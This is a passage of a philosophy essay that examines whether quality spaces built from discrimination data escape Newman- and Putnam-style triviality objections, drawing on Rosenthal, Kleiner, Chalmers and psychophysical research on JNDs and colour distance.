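Even a relation with the right causes does not give meaning to every feature of the space that a theorist draws. Isaac (2014), in *Structural Realism for Secondary Qualities*, uses temperature as an example. If it is 100 °F in Houston and 50 °F in Anchorage, Houston is not twice as hot, because the 2:1 ratio depends on the scale. In Celsius the figures are 37.8 and 10. Isaac counts a feature as representing something only if it stays the same under every acceptable change of scale. Similarly, we could renumber the tones from 10 to 16 without changing any matches, so tone 4 does not have twice as much of any quality as tone 2. But tone 3 lies between tones 2 and 4 under any acceptable numbering.

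Unlike Rosenthal, Isaac concludes that similarities among colours as we experience them too are artefacts and represent nothing, because they do not seem to correspond to physical similarities among coloured surfaces. This conclusion is compatible with identifying qualities by discrimination, which requires the similarity relation to be real in the perceiver. The relation can be real in the perceiver without matching any relation among surfaces.

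### Putnam's "just more theory"

The theorist specifies the relation with words such as "matches" and "causes". In *Models and Reality* (1980), Putnam argued that words cannot single out the relation. He used the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem from logic, which implies that if a theory in standard (first-order) logic is true of one infinite collection, it is also true of others of different infinite sizes. Isaac notes that such a theory does not even fix how many things there are, which was the one thing a theory could still fix under Newman's argument. One can reply that words have the right meanings because they are causally connected to the right things. Putnam responds that this is "just more theory", because the reply adds a sentence to the theory, and we can reinterpret the word "causally" in that sentence like any other word.

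Putnam gave a simpler version of the argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), and we can apply it to the tones. Let "tone 0" still refer to tone 0, but let "tone 1" refer to tone 3, "tone 2" to tone 6, "tone 3" to tone 2, "tone 4" to tone 5, "tone 5" to tone 1 and "tone 6" to tone 4. Let "matches" refer to the reordered relation. The sentence "tone 0 matches tone 1" is still true, because the reordered relation holds between tones 0 and 3. "Tone 0 does not match tone 2" is also still true, because tones 0 and 6 are not neighbours in the new order. Every sentence in the experimenter's record of matches stays true, although "matches" now refers to a relation between tones that the listener easily tells apart. If the experimenter adds that matching is the relation that results from the listener's hearing, we can reinterpret "results from" and "hearing" so that this is true too.

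David Lewis answered in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that the constraint is causation itself, not a sentence about causation. On this view, the word "matching" must refer to the relation that actually results from the listener's hearing. The reshuffled interpretation makes the sentence "matching results from the listener's hearing" true, but it fails this requirement because her hearing does not lead her to confuse tones 0 and 3.

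Lewis is right about what makes the structural claim true. Changing what "matches" refers to has no effect on the listener, who still gets tones 0 and 3 right on 86% of trials. But his answer does not prove that our words refer to what we think they do. He states the constraint using the word "causation" and assumes that the word refers to causation. A follower of Putnam can ask what ensures this, and can reinterpret the words of any explanation given in reply.

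I don't think a quality-space theorist has to settle that dispute, because it does not concern qualities in particular. The same reshuffling works on "mercury is denser than iron" and every other sentence of physics. Newman's objection was more damaging because it made only Russell's purely structural claims nearly empty, without affecting claims about a definite relation. If statements about what a listener can tell apart have as much content as statements about density, the theorist has a good enough reply to the triviality objection. Putnam's argument also relies on ordinary reference, since anyone who explains that "tone 1" now refers to tone 3 expects us to know which tone is tone 3. The argument is no stronger when the perceiver is an animal without language, because the words being reinterpreted are the experimenter's.

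Lewis did not think causation was the whole answer. He held that some relations are more natural than others, an idea he took from G. H. Merrill, and that our words can refer only to the natural ones. Kleiner doubts that naturalness solves Newman's problem, because scientists may change their minds about what is natural and because saying which relations are natural may require non-structural language.

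Isaac does not require the relations to be natural or to have any other special metaphysical status. He says it is enough for researchers to have accepted them as candidates before looking for a correspondence. This seems too weak by itself, because an experimenter could accept the reordered relation as a candidate before testing anyone. That relation would still fail as an account of the listener's hearing, because she can tell tones 0 and 3 apart whatever the experimenter accepted beforehand.

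### Giving up pure structuralism

A theorist who names the relation is no longer a pure structuralist. Frigg and Votsis, in a 2011 survey of structural realism (roughly, the view that science gives us knowledge of the world's structure), illustrate the difference with the relation "denser than". A realist thinks we know what it is for mercury to be denser than iron. A pure structuralist thinks we know only the relation's formal properties, such as transitivity, which means that if one thing is denser than a second and the second is denser than a third, the first is denser than the third. The discrimination theorist sides with the realist, since she knows what it is for a listener to fail to tell two tones apart and uses this to pick out the relation.

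In response to Newman, Russell gave up pure structuralism, his claim that structure was all we could know of the unperceived world. Isaac recounts that Russell wrote to Newman in 1928, accepted the force of his criticism, and suggested that we might know directly from our own perceptions a relation called co-punctuality (roughly, the overlap of several events in one region of space and time).

Rosenthal never made such a claim about qualities. He wanted to explain what a quality is by its relations to other qualities, and his method used stimuli and responses from the start. Chalmers is willing to call an account weakly structural even if it takes the notion of a phenomenal dimension for granted, much as a structural account of physics does with laws and spacetime. By that standard, an account that takes causes and responses for granted is structural too.

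Chalmers also suggests that a structural description is one that Mary could understand. Mary is the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She could understand every result of a discrimination experiment on colours, but Chalmers objects that she still would not know what seeing red is like. This objection would stand even if everyone agreed that the relation was not arbitrary.

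Kleiner tries to solve the problem without naming a relation. His stronger version of C2 requires only that some suitable property of experience exists, such as the similarity of two shades of red. A list of pairs does not guarantee that there is such a property, so the condition is not trivial.

But Kleiner's condition limits Rosenthal, who needs quality spaces without symmetries. Kleiner argues that no property can meet the condition for a relation that is preserved only when every element stays in place. The condition would therefore rule out any single relation that gave every quality a unique place, as Rosenthal would like. Kleiner does allow structures in which several relations remove the symmetries only in combination. The discrimination theorist does not need this exception, because an experimenter can find out which stimuli match whether or not the pattern of matches is symmetrical.

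Mentioning the stimuli also helps to distinguish qualities. Seven shades of grey could match in the same pattern as the seven tones, with each shade matching only itself and its neighbours. If only the pattern counted, a grey and a tone in corresponding places would be the same quality. The discrimination theorist can say that lights elicit the qualities in one row and sounds elicit those in the other.

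Still, a stimulus cannot identify a quality by itself. Isaac describes someone who cools one hand, warms the other and puts both in a bucket of lukewarm water. The water feels warm to the cooled hand and cool to the warmed one, so we cannot tell from its temperature which sensation a hand is having. Yet with either hand, if it stayed in the same condition, the person could rank a series of buckets from coolest to warmest. We need the stimuli to find out which relation orders the sensations, but a sensation's identity depends on its place in that order.

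The main difficulty arises when we compare perceivers. Suppose that a bat hears seven ultrasonic tones and confuses only neighbouring ones, just as the human listener does with her seven tones. If structure alone determined the qualities, the bat's row of qualities would be the same as hers. A theorist who also relies on the stimuli cannot draw that conclusion, because the listener hears none of the bat's tones. Nor can the theorist conclude that the qualities differ, because different stimuli can elicit the same quality, as different mixtures of wavelengths do in human colour vision. To decide, the theorist needs a rule for comparing qualities between perceivers, and the matches within each perceiver do not provide one.

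## What stimuli never yet presented add

An experiment produces a finite record of responses, but a capacity to discriminate also covers stimuli that nobody has presented. Two systems can therefore have the same record but different capacities. Suppose an experimenter records a listener's answers in a pitch test, then replaces the listener with a tape that plays back those answers in order. The tape gets the same score as the listener if the experimenter repeats the tones in the same order. If she shuffles the tones, the recorded answers no longer correspond to them, and the tape's success rate falls to about 50%.

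Rosenthal's method depends on capacities for discrimination. Even a just-noticeable difference depends on stimuli beyond those in the test, namely closer ones that the individual would fail to tell apart. His quality space is also meant to include every quality an individual can have at a given time, far more than any experiment could elicit. The relation that orders the space must therefore hold counterfactually, for stimuli that an experimenter could have presented as well as for those she did.

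### An eighth tone

The listener in the earlier example can tell two of the seven tones apart when their values differ by at least 2. Now add a tone with the value 2.5. The formula that gave her success rates for the first seven tones gives these results for the new one:

| Tone compared with 2.5 | Trials she gets right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | tells apart |
| 1 | 70% | matches |
| 2 | 57% | matches |
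| 3 | 57% | matches |
| 4 | 70% | matches |
| 5 | 81% | tells apart |
| 6 | 89% | tells apart |

These facts about her hearing hold even if nobody ever plays tone 2.5. A list of matches for the original 21 pairs contains nothing about the new tone. The new tone adds seven pairs, so we could extend the list in 2⁷, or 128, ways, all of which fit the original list equally well. Her hearing makes exactly one of them correct, though the experimenter might predict the wrong one. For example, if she had damage to a narrow band of frequencies around 2.5, her success rates there would differ from those in the table, and a different extension would be correct.

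The new tone also changes the distances between the old ones. Tones 1 and 4 were three steps apart, counting each move between matching tones as one step. They are now two steps apart because tone 2.5 matches both. If we include every possible tone from 0 to 6, tones 0 and 6 are four steps apart instead of six. The order of the tones stays the same, but the earlier distances depended partly on which tones the experimenter had picked. A theorist who wants distances to be facts about the listener has to count steps through all the tones the listener could hear.

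### A rival rule for every tone

Counterfactual support does not by itself exclude the rival relations that Newman's construction provides. The rival in the earlier example put the tones in the order 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4. This list covers only seven tones, but we can easily turn it into a rule for all of them. Each listed tone's place is its position in the new order, counting from 0, so tone 3 has place 1, tone 6 has place 2 and tone 2 has place 3. A tone between two whole numbers has the place of the lower one plus the remaining fraction, so tone 2.5 has place 3.5. Two tones are "partners" if their places differ by less than 2.

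This rule gives an answer for every pair of tones, including pairs that nobody has played. It makes tone 2.5 a partner of tones 1, 2, 5 and 6 but not of 0, 3 or 4. It also gives us counterfactuals that are true by arithmetic, regardless of what anyone can hear. For example, if the experimenter had played tones 2.5 and 6, she would have played two partners.

The rule does not describe how the listener responds. She would get 89% of trials right with tones 2.5 and 6, which the rule pairs, and only 57% with tones 2.5 and 3, which it separates. Requiring a relation to cover new stimuli therefore rules out nothing unless we also ask which relation her hearing produces. New stimuli then matter, because a relation that agrees with her on all 21 original pairs but makes tone 2.5 match only itself would pass every test with the first seven tones, and only her responses to the eighth would show that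 it is wrong.

### Rocks, clocks and dials

A similar problem arises in Putnam's argument that every physical system implements every finite state automaton. The argument, from an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), concerns automata without inputs, whose next state depends only on the present one. Putnam divided the history of an arbitrary system, such as a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages. He argued that an ordinary system is never in the same total physical state twice, so no two stages share a state. If we call the odd-numbered stages "A" and the even-numbered stages "B", the rock implements a machine that alternates between states A and B.

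Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that this procedure reproduces a single run of the automaton, just as the tape reproduces a single session with the listener. A system implements the rule "A leads to B" only if it would go into B however it came to be in A. A rock fails this test because a slight change in its surroundings could have sent it into some other state. Putnam had argued that each stage of the rock determines the next, but Chalmers points out that the argument also relies on information about the surroundings during the next stage. Also, if the automaton has a rule "C leads to D" and state C does not occur between 12:00 and 12:07, nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule.

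Chalmers then shows that a system needs only two simple parts to meet both demands. One is a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states whatever its surroundings, and the other is a dial, which stays in whichever position someone puts it. For example, an automaton might have four rules: A leads to B, B leads to A, C leads to D, and D leads to A. We can label the combined states of clock and dial as follows.

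| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

Suppose the dial is actually at 1. The system then alternates between A and B and never enters C. But if the dial had been at 2, the system would have started in C and gone to D, so the counterfactual about C is true. With enough dial positions and a clock that doesn't run out, the same method works for every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that these automata have too little structure to describe a mind.

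Inputs make the task harder because the next state then depends on the input as well as the present state, and a clock advances in the same way whatever the input. But Chalmers finds a simple device for this case too, an input memory that goes into a different state for every possible series of inputs. A system with an input memory, a dial and the right outputs for all inputs implements every automaton with those inputs and outputs. One of his examples is a machine that tests whether a number is prime and then outputs zero whatever the answer. A machine that only outputs zero would implement it if it had an input memory and a dial.

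Chalmers responds by giving states an internal structure. Each state of his "combinatorial state automaton" is a list of values, each value belongs to a separate physical part, and the rules specify how each part depends on the others. The parts must be able to vary independently. A system could fake this structure only if every part recorded the previous state of every other part. A system with three parts would then triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that such fakes are still logically possible and that his definition needs a further condition to exclude them.

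A clock and a dial cannot imitate the listener, because they would go through the same states whichever tones the experimenter played. A system has her matching relation only if it would give the right responses to all the tones, including those nobody plays. But a device with an input memory could store each tone, look up the response in a large enough table, and match exactly the tones she does. Counterfactuals about stimuli can therefore determine how the stimuli are related without showing how the states inside the system are organised. To find that out, we would need to know what would happen if one part of the system changed while the others stayed the same.

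Counterfactuals also don't guarantee that only one description fits a system, because a description that fits very few systems may not be the only one that fits them. Chalmers accepts that most systems implement more than one automaton, and Shagrir, in *computation implementation cognition*, examines whether other theories of implementation can avoid this result.

### Can an unused capacity affect a quality?

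Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects that experience cannot depend on what a system would have done in other circumstances. He imagines a robot that has experiences because of the program it runs. The robot looks at a red square and repeatedly reports its colour. Engineers then remove, one by one, the parts of the program that it would have used only if the square had been another colour, until the robot can only run through one fixed sequence. Nothing that actually happens in the robot changes, so Bishop thinks its experience cannot change either, although it has lost its sensitivity to other colours.

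If Bishop is right, Rosenthal has a problem, because he identifies each quality by the discriminations it makes possible. His account implies that the robot would no longer have the same quality once the engineers removed its responses to slightly different reds, even though the square in front of it stayed the same. This is odd, but things often lose capacities they aren't using. A car with disconnected brakes has lost the capacity to stop, even while it cruises along an empty road exactly as before. Rosenthal can add that Bishop's intuition concerns conscious experience, which Rosenthal separates from quality. That answer is incomplete, because he also uses the role of qualities in perception to explain how they consciously appear.

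Bishop supports his intuition with a second case, in which damage to the link between the robot's camera and its image memory leaves the memory permanently registering a red square. The robot no longer responds to what is in front of it, but Bishop thinks its experience of red would remain. However, most of the relevant counterfactuals are still true after the damage, because the rest of the program would respond differently if the memory held a different image. Chalmers makes a similar point about people whose senses have stopped working. Their visual cortex would still respond to stimulation, so he counts that stimulation as the input. Bishop's engineers, by contrast, remove the machinery that would respond.

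Bishop's argument bears on whether a capacity to discriminate determines a quality. It does not bring back the triviality objection, because even if experience does not depend on unused capacities, some systems still have a given capacity to discriminate and others do not.

### Kleiner's variation condition

Kleiner's own solution to the triviality problem also looks beyond the actual case. It comes from earlier work with Tim Ludwig. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, define a variation as a change from one experience to another, together with a map *v* that says what each property of the first experience becomes in the second. For a relation R and two items *b*₁ and *b*₂ that it relates:

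- *v* preserves R for *b*₁ and *b*₂ if R also holds between *v*(*b*₁) and *v*(*b*₂) after the change.
- *v* preserves a property *p* relative to *b*₁ and *b*₂ if *p* is present relative to them before the change and relative to *v*(*b*₁) and *v*(*b*₂) after it.

A property *p* corresponds to a relation R if, for any pair, a variation preserves *p* relative to that pair exactly when it preserves R for that pair. A relation belongs to the structure of experience only if some property of experience corresponds to it.

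Their main example uses a fixed red reference chip and two other colour chips, the first blue and the second orange. The experience includes an impression that the first chip is less like the reference than the second is. If we swap the blue and orange chips, this order of similarity no longer holds and the impression disappears. If we instead replace blue with green and orange with pink, both the order and the impression remain. The order of relative similarity therefore passes the test, because the impression persists and vanishes with it.

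The same test excludes a list that puts a toothache between the smell of coffee and the sound of middle C, unless some feature of experience is present exactly when that arrangement is. It also excludes some less arbitrary structures. Kleiner and Ludwig argue that colours have no metric structure in experience, since we experience two shades as more or less alike but not as a particular number of degrees apart. A distance counted in JNDs would presumably fail for the same reason. This is not a problem for Rosenthal, because he offers the count as a measure of what a perceiver can discriminate and does not claim that anyone experiences it.

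The definitions imply that *p* must be present for all the pairs that R relates and for no others. If *p* were absent for some related pair, a variation from that pair to another related pair would preserve R but not *p*. If *p* were present for an unrelated pair, a variation from a related pair to that one would preserve *p* but not R. The condition therefore requires only that R hold between exactly those items that share some experienced relation. Whether it has any content depends on what we count as a property of experience. If any set of pairs counts, so does the list with the toothache, and the condition is empty again. Kleiner means properties that people actually experience, and he suggests that his solution may separate real relations from fictional ones. But the variations do not separate them, just as extending the rival rule to every tone did not make it true of the listener.

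### Symmetry and inversion

Rosenthal uses symmetry to argue that nobody's qualities could be inverted without our being able to detect it. Suppose one person's colour qualities were swapped relative to another's. If colour space has no axis of symmetry, the swap changes which qualities are close to which. Since those relations reflect what each person can discriminate, tests would reveal the difference. If colour space did have an axis of symmetry, the swapped shades would on his view be the same quality, so there would be no inversion to detect.

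Rosenthal's need for asymmetry seemed earlier to conflict with Kleiner's claim that no property can correspond to a single relation without symmetries. Kleiner makes the claim to answer the worry that, under his method, we cannot tell two different relations apart by their symmetries if neither has any. Each would be preserved only by leaving every item in place.

I think the conflict disappears when we apply Kleiner's formal definitions, which concern particular related items and not the whole space at once. Reversing the row of seven tones left every match unchanged, but this fails once tone 2.5 is added, because tone 1 then matches three other tones and tone 5 only two. No exchange of the eight tones preserves all the matches. But a change from hearing tones 0 and 1 to hearing tones 5 and 6 still preserves matching for that pair, since the tones match both before and after. Suppose that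 matching tones also give an impression of sounding alike, and that other pairs do not. The impression persists when we change to tones 5 and 6 and vanishes when we change to tones 0 and 6. It therefore corresponds to matching in exactly Kleiner's sense, although the matching relation has no symmetries.

Kleiner's proof does not cover this case. It assumes that no variation preserves the relation for any of the items it relates. By his own definition, however, a change from one related pair to another always preserves the relation for that pair. The proof also assumes that at least two experiences contain related items and uses such a change between them, so its first assumption cannot be true. The colour-chip example supports the same conclusion. If no two colours in a finite set are equally similar to the reference, their order has no symmetries, yet Kleiner and Ludwig show that an experienced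 property corresponds to that order.

Rosenthal still has to show that real quality spaces are asymmetrical, and the tones suggest that a single row will be symmetrical. The eighth tone broke the symmetry only because we added 2.5 without adding 3.5. If we add both, or every possible tone from 0 to 6, we can again reverse the row without changing any matches. The same holds if the listener needs larger differences to tell high tones apart than low ones, because we can renumber the tones so that each just noticeable step spans 2 units. Two tones then match whenever their new numbers differ by less than 2, so reversing the row preserves every match. Rosenthal's claim about whole senses could still be true, because sounds also vary in loudness and timbre, and colours vary in three dimensions. But any asymmetry must come from the way the dimensions combine, or from something other than matching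 at a single success rate.

### Which counterfactuals count

Counterfactuals are safest for stimuli within the tested range. Tone 2.5 lies between tones whose success rates the experimenter knows, so she has good reason to expect her formula to apply to it. The listener's space also includes tones outside that range, as far as the listener can hear. Tone 7, for example, belongs in the space even if nobody has tested anything above tone 6, and it would give tone 6 another match. The experimenter has weaker evidence about such tones, because the physical size of a JND can change from one part of a range to another.

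The relevant counterfactuals change the stimulus and leave the perceiver as she is, so discriminations that the listener could make only after further learning should not count. Suppose a month of practice would enable her to tell tones 2 and 3 apart. If that made them discriminable now, she would count as able to discriminate two tones that she currently confuses. Rosenthal avoids this by testing one individual at one time. The restriction is also needed to exclude the rival order of tones. The listener would confuse tones 0 and 3 if she wore the box that swaps the tones before they reach her ears, so if we allowed changes to the system, the rival relation would be hers as well.

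Kleiner and Ludwig face a similar choice. Their test can cover all the experiences that the laws of nature allow a subject to have, or only those that an experimenter can induce, and they note that the choice may affect which structures we can find. If the test included experiences that the subject would have only after years of training, it would combine the structures of several stages of her life.

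In practice, it is hard to keep the perceiver the same, because an experimenter needs many trials to estimate a success rate and the listener may improve during them. The problem is worse with animals, which need training before they can respond at all. One precaution is to train a pigeon with two very different colours, then introduce closer shades without rewarding either response. If the pigeon responds differently to the new shades from the start, it could already tell them apart. If it does so only after rewards for that particular pair, the training may have created the ability, so the experimenter has no grounds for including the distinction in the bird's earlier quality space.

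## Whether telling apart fixes similarity

A quality space orders mental qualities by similarity, but a discrimination test shows only which pairs of stimuli a perceiver can tell apart. Rosenthal derives the ordering by counting just noticeable differences (JNDs). He holds that the degree of similarity between two mental qualities is a function of the number of JNDs between the stimuli that those qualities enable a person to discriminate, and that there is "no measure of similarity or difference other than number of JNDs".

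Brightness is a simple case. According to Weber's law, which holds approximately for many kinds of stimulus, a JND is a constant fraction of the stimulus's intensity. Suppose that a person just notices a 10% change in the intensity of a lamp. Starting from 100 units, her JNDs take her to 110, then 121, then 133.1. The number of JNDs between intensities *a* and *b* is

N(*a*, *b*) = log(*b*/*a*) / log(1.1)

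This comes to about 7.3 both from 100 to 200 and from 200 to 400. By Rosenthal's measure, a lamp at 200 is therefore as similar to one at 100 as to one at 400, even though the second physical gap is twice as large. The experimenter gets this result without asking anyone how similar the lamps look.

The number of JNDs between two colours also depends on the route. In a ring of 12 vivid hues, each one JND from the next, opposite hues are six JNDs apart around the ring. But duller colours fill the space inside the ring, and if JNDs are the same size everywhere, the direct route through grey is only about 3.8 JNDs long, because a circle 12 units around is 12/π units across. So the distance between two colours has to be the length of the shortest route through any colours the person can see.

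### Lyre's objection

The philosopher Holger Lyre objects that JNDs provide only "pairwise discriminations", which cannot "order our experiences", and concludes that we need subjective judgements of similarity. Rosenthal replies that a subjective appearance of red is just how things appear to someone who sees a red object. He therefore thinks that JNDs between types of stimulus also determine how our experiences are ordered.

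Lyre's objection is too strong if it concerns only order. One pair of tones does not establish an order, but the full list of matching pairs was enough to put the seven tones in a row. Degrees of similarity are harder to get. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, gives an order relation and a metric function as examples of what can connect the points of a mathematical space. An order relation can determine which shade lies between which others, whereas a metric function gives every pair a distance. Three shades at positions 0, 1 and 3 have the same order as three shades at 0, 2 and 3, but the middle shade is more like the first in the first row and more like the last in the second.

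Rosenthal can distinguish the two rows by counting the JNDs on each side of the middle shade. His reply to Lyre then commits him to predicting that the middle shade will look more like whichever end is fewer JNDs away. If people regularly said otherwise, JNDs would not order their experiences the way he claims.

### Spaces built from judgements of similarity

Psychologists usually construct a quality space by asking people about similarity directly. They then use multidimensional scaling, a technique for finding a low-dimensional representation of the distances between stimuli (Fleming and Shea 2024). In the version Rosenthal discusses, the experimenter presents three samples and asks whether the first is more like the second or the third. Ten colours yield 360 such questions, because each of the ten can come first and the other nine form 36 pairs. A computer then arranges ten points so that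 their distances agree with as many of the answers as possible, which gives a map with distances even though nobody estimated any. The computer tries a line first, then a plane if the fit is poor, and so on.

Austen Clark, another philosopher who explains qualities by their places in a space, prefers this approach. He wants to define a quality by its similarities to other qualities and "mention no stimuli". He also argues against measuring relative similarity by counting JNDs, because the distance between JND stimuli varies. Rosenthal accepts that it varies but thinks it does so much less than any other measure.

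Clark also wanted a method that works for animals, so he adopted a suggestion from Quine. Roughly, stimulus *a* is more similar to *b* than to *c* if a response that an animal has learned to make to *a* carries over to *b* but not to *c*. For example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at orange might also peck at red but not at green. Rosenthal rejects this because, as Quine admitted, the relation leaves many stimuli uncompared, and because different learned responses would probably carry over to different stimuli. He also doubts Clark's suggestion that we could use the rate at which animals confuse stimuli. He concludes that only subjective judgements remain, and he thinks people are even less reliable about relative similarity than about whether two qualities are the same. He grants that orange is plainly more like red than like green, but asks whether red is more like turquoise than like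 forest green. He says it is unclear how even to think about such questions without a general account of relative similarity.

He also objects that multidimensional scaling makes each quality's identity depend on its similarity to every other quality in the space, not just to its nearest neighbours. He therefore accepts scaling as a practical shortcut but not as an account of what qualities are.

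Kob (2023), in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, reviews criticisms of both methods. Similarity judgements can change with context, and they can be asymmetrical, but distance must be the same in both directions. JNDs may measure perception rather than experience, though this criticism matters less to Rosenthal because he identifies qualities by their role in perception.

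Rosenthal's distrust is most reasonable when people compare their own mental states. But, as he notes, an experimenter could present triads of physical stimuli instead. Someone who says which of two colour patches is more different from a third is judging the patches, as she would in a discrimination test. If relative similarity had no clear meaning in such cases, we would expect answers too inconsistent to model. But in colour experiments, people's answers have been regular enough to model. These experiments also provide the best evidence on whether counting JNDs gives the right distances.

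### Do small colour differences add up?

The idea that large colour differences are sums of small ones goes back at least to the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century. In its modern form, we first measure how far a colour must change in each direction before a person notices. These thresholds form a small ellipsoid around the colour. *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information* (2026) connects the ellipsoids to the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex (V1). Fisher information measures how precisely one could work out the colour from the cells' variable responses. For a small change **Δ** from a colour **s**,

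distance² ≈ **Δ**ᵀ I(**s**) **Δ**

where I(**s**) is a table of numbers (a matrix) that gives the Fisher information at **s**. Where the information is high, even a small physical change covers a large distance. The experimenter's choice of success rate multiplies all these distances by the same factor, so it does not affect which of two distances is greater.

A space with such a local rule for distance is called Riemannian, after the mathematician Bernhard Riemann. The distance between two remote colours is the length of the shortest path between them, so distances along that path must add up. If B lies on the shortest path from A to C, then

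*d*(A, C) = *d*(A, B) + *d*(B, C)

Bujack, Teti and colleagues (2022), in *The non-Riemannian nature of perceptual color space*, tested this equation with shades of grey. People judged which of two shades was more similar to a reference shade. Some shades were close to the reference and others were far from it. The researchers fitted two models to the answers. The first placed the greys on a line and required distances to add up. The second applied a further function to each distance before predicting the answer. Brainard (2022), in *Proximity matters*, a commentary on the experiment, reports that the second model predicted the answers substantially better, and that its function shrank large distances relative to small ones. For example, if A and B differ by 10 units and B and C by another 10, the difference between A and C might look like only 15. The researchers call this "diminishing returns".

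Brainard finds the test compelling but has two reservations. Bujack and Teti's team assumed that the shortest path between two greys runs through other greys. This is plausible, since a detour through a colour would be surprising, but they did not test it. They also collected the answers online and combined them across participants, so distances might add up for each individual even though they do not for the group.

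Rosenthal could accept diminishing returns among greys. He says that similarity is "a function of" the number of JNDs, which does not require that twice as many JNDs make a difference look twice as large. Fleming and Shea mention the psychologist Roger Shepard's law, by which perceived similarity falls exponentially with distance. If similarity is *e*⁻ᵈ, it falls from 1 to 0.37 over the first unit of distance, to 0.14 over the second and to 0.05 over the third. Each further unit reduces similarity by less, although the distances themselves add up. So long as the same function applies everywhere, a pair separated by more JNDs is always less similar than a pair separated by fewer.

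Stark, Turton and Bujack (2025), in *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space*, tested whether one function is enough. They chose two lines of equally light colours, from green to pink and from blue to orange, that earlier data suggested were close to shortest paths. Each of 755 online participants saw 60 triads and chose the outer colour that was more different from the middle one. Each triad received about 120 answers. On both lines, participants were less accurate when the differences were larger, and models that allowed for diminishing returns predicted new answers better. The paper's text and tables give different sizes for the drop in accuracy, but both show a clear drop on each line. A function fitted to one line did less well on the other, so Stark and colleagues conclude that the strength of the effect varies across colour space.

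This result threatens even the looser version of JND counting. Suppose that perceived difference grows as the square root of the number of JNDs in one region and as its 0.6 power in another. Then 20 JNDs in the first region would give a perceived difference of about 4.5, while 16 JNDs in the second would give about 5.3. The pair with fewer JNDs between them would look less alike, so counting JNDs would put the two pairs in the wrong order.

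But Stark and colleagues spaced their colours with a standard colour-difference formula, which predicts discriminability only approximately, rather than by counting JNDs. If the formula is less accurate on one line than on the other, the fitted functions could differ for that reason. Stark and colleagues partly allowed for this by also fitting a separate scale to each line, and the functions still did not transfer. But those scales also came from similarity judgements, so the experiment did not directly compare the judgements with each participant's own thresholds.

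The triad evidence for shrinking is also open to another explanation. On a single line, a function that shrinks large distances never changes which of two outer colours is farther from the middle one. It can only make the choice harder. The evidence therefore depends on how often participants chose wrongly, and the models assume that judgements of large and small differences are equally variable. If people are more erratic in judging large differences, as someone might confuse lengths of 50 and 52 centimetres more often than 10 and 12, accuracy would fall even if distances added up.

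Additivity is doubtful for colour, though nobody has shown that it fails for individuals when we count their own JNDs. *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, which measured eight people's thresholds in detail, establishes distances for small differences but treats their relation to large ones as a longstanding question. It cites evidence that a colour midway between two others does not always look equally similar to both, which counts against a flat (Euclidean) space but not against every curved one. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* (2024) suggests that colour categories matter more as differences grow, which could also make large differences depart from a sum of small ones. According to *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space* (2026), researchers still have no generally accepted measure of perceived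 colour difference.

### The same thresholds from different responses

Additivity can hold for JNDs without matching how intense stimuli seem. Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, explain why. Let μ(*s*) be a person's average internal response to a stimulus of intensity *s*, and σ(*s*) the standard deviation of those responses. Her sensitivity to a small change is

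D(*s*) = |μ′(*s*)| / σ(*s*)

where μ′(*s*) is the rate at which the average response changes. A change is easy to detect if it alters the average response a lot or if the responses vary little. Thresholds reveal only the ratio, so different pairs of μ and σ can produce the same thresholds. Zhou and colleagues give three that all produce Weber's law. The last two columns of the table apply them to the lamps.

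| Average response | Standard deviation | Increase from 100 to 200 | Increase from 200 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log *s* | constant | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| *s* | proportional to *s* | 100 | 200 |
| (log *s*)² | square root of the average | 6.9 | 7.8 |

With suitable scaling, all three give the person the same JNDs, and so 7.3 for each doubling of intensity. But the average response to the middle lamp is halfway between the average responses to the other two only in the first row. In the second row, it is twice as close to the response to the dimmer lamp as to the response to the brighter one.

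Zhou and colleagues propose finding out which row is right by combining thresholds with ratings of intensity, assuming that ratings reflect the average response. In the 1950s, the psychologist S. S. Stevens and others found that ratings are often proportional to a power of intensity, *s*ᵅ. The power α was 0.33 for the brightness of a small target and 3.5 for electric shocks to the fingertips. When intensity doubles twice, the second doubling adds 2ᵅ times as much to the rating as the first, which is 1.3 times as much for brightness and 11 times as much for shock. If brightness and shock both followed Weber's law exactly, the second doubling would still contain as many JNDs as the first. Zhou and colleagues show that Weber's law and a power law with any such α can both hold if the standard deviation of the response is proportional to its average.

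They then tested the framework on five kinds of stimulus for which other researchers had measured both thresholds and ratings. They report that the framework, combined with a model of noise based on recordings from neurons, accurately predicted the ratings. This is encouraging but not a severe test, because they could adjust three numbers for each prediction and the ratings usually rise smoothly with intensity. *An internal representation of contrast based on magnitude estimation compatible with discrimination* used a more direct design, in which the same five participants both discriminated and rated contrasts. It found that an internal representation of contrast based on the ratings was compatible with the discrimination results.

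Saddler, Dau and McDermott (2026), in *Perceptual sensitivity is explained by optimization for ecological tasks*, question whether internal noise sets thresholds at all. They trained a computer model to locate and recognise everyday sounds, then estimated 1,632 thresholds by testing how well a simple classifier could separate the model's responses. The model's thresholds closely matched human ones, and they suggest that thresholds depend on how separable the responses are rather than on intrinsic noise in the nerves. If so, the distance between the averages of two groups of responses still does not determine a threshold, because it does not determine how well the groups separate.

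Rosenthal could reply that these ratings are irrelevant. A large difference in average response does not help a person discriminate if the responses vary too much, so it should not count as a difference in perceptual role. This reply is consistent, and the number of JNDs remains a fact about the perceiver. But the reply undermines his claim that there is no other measure of similarity. Ratings and triads are other measures, and when they disagree with the JND count, he needs a reason to favor the count as the measure of similarity.

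### Gert's objection

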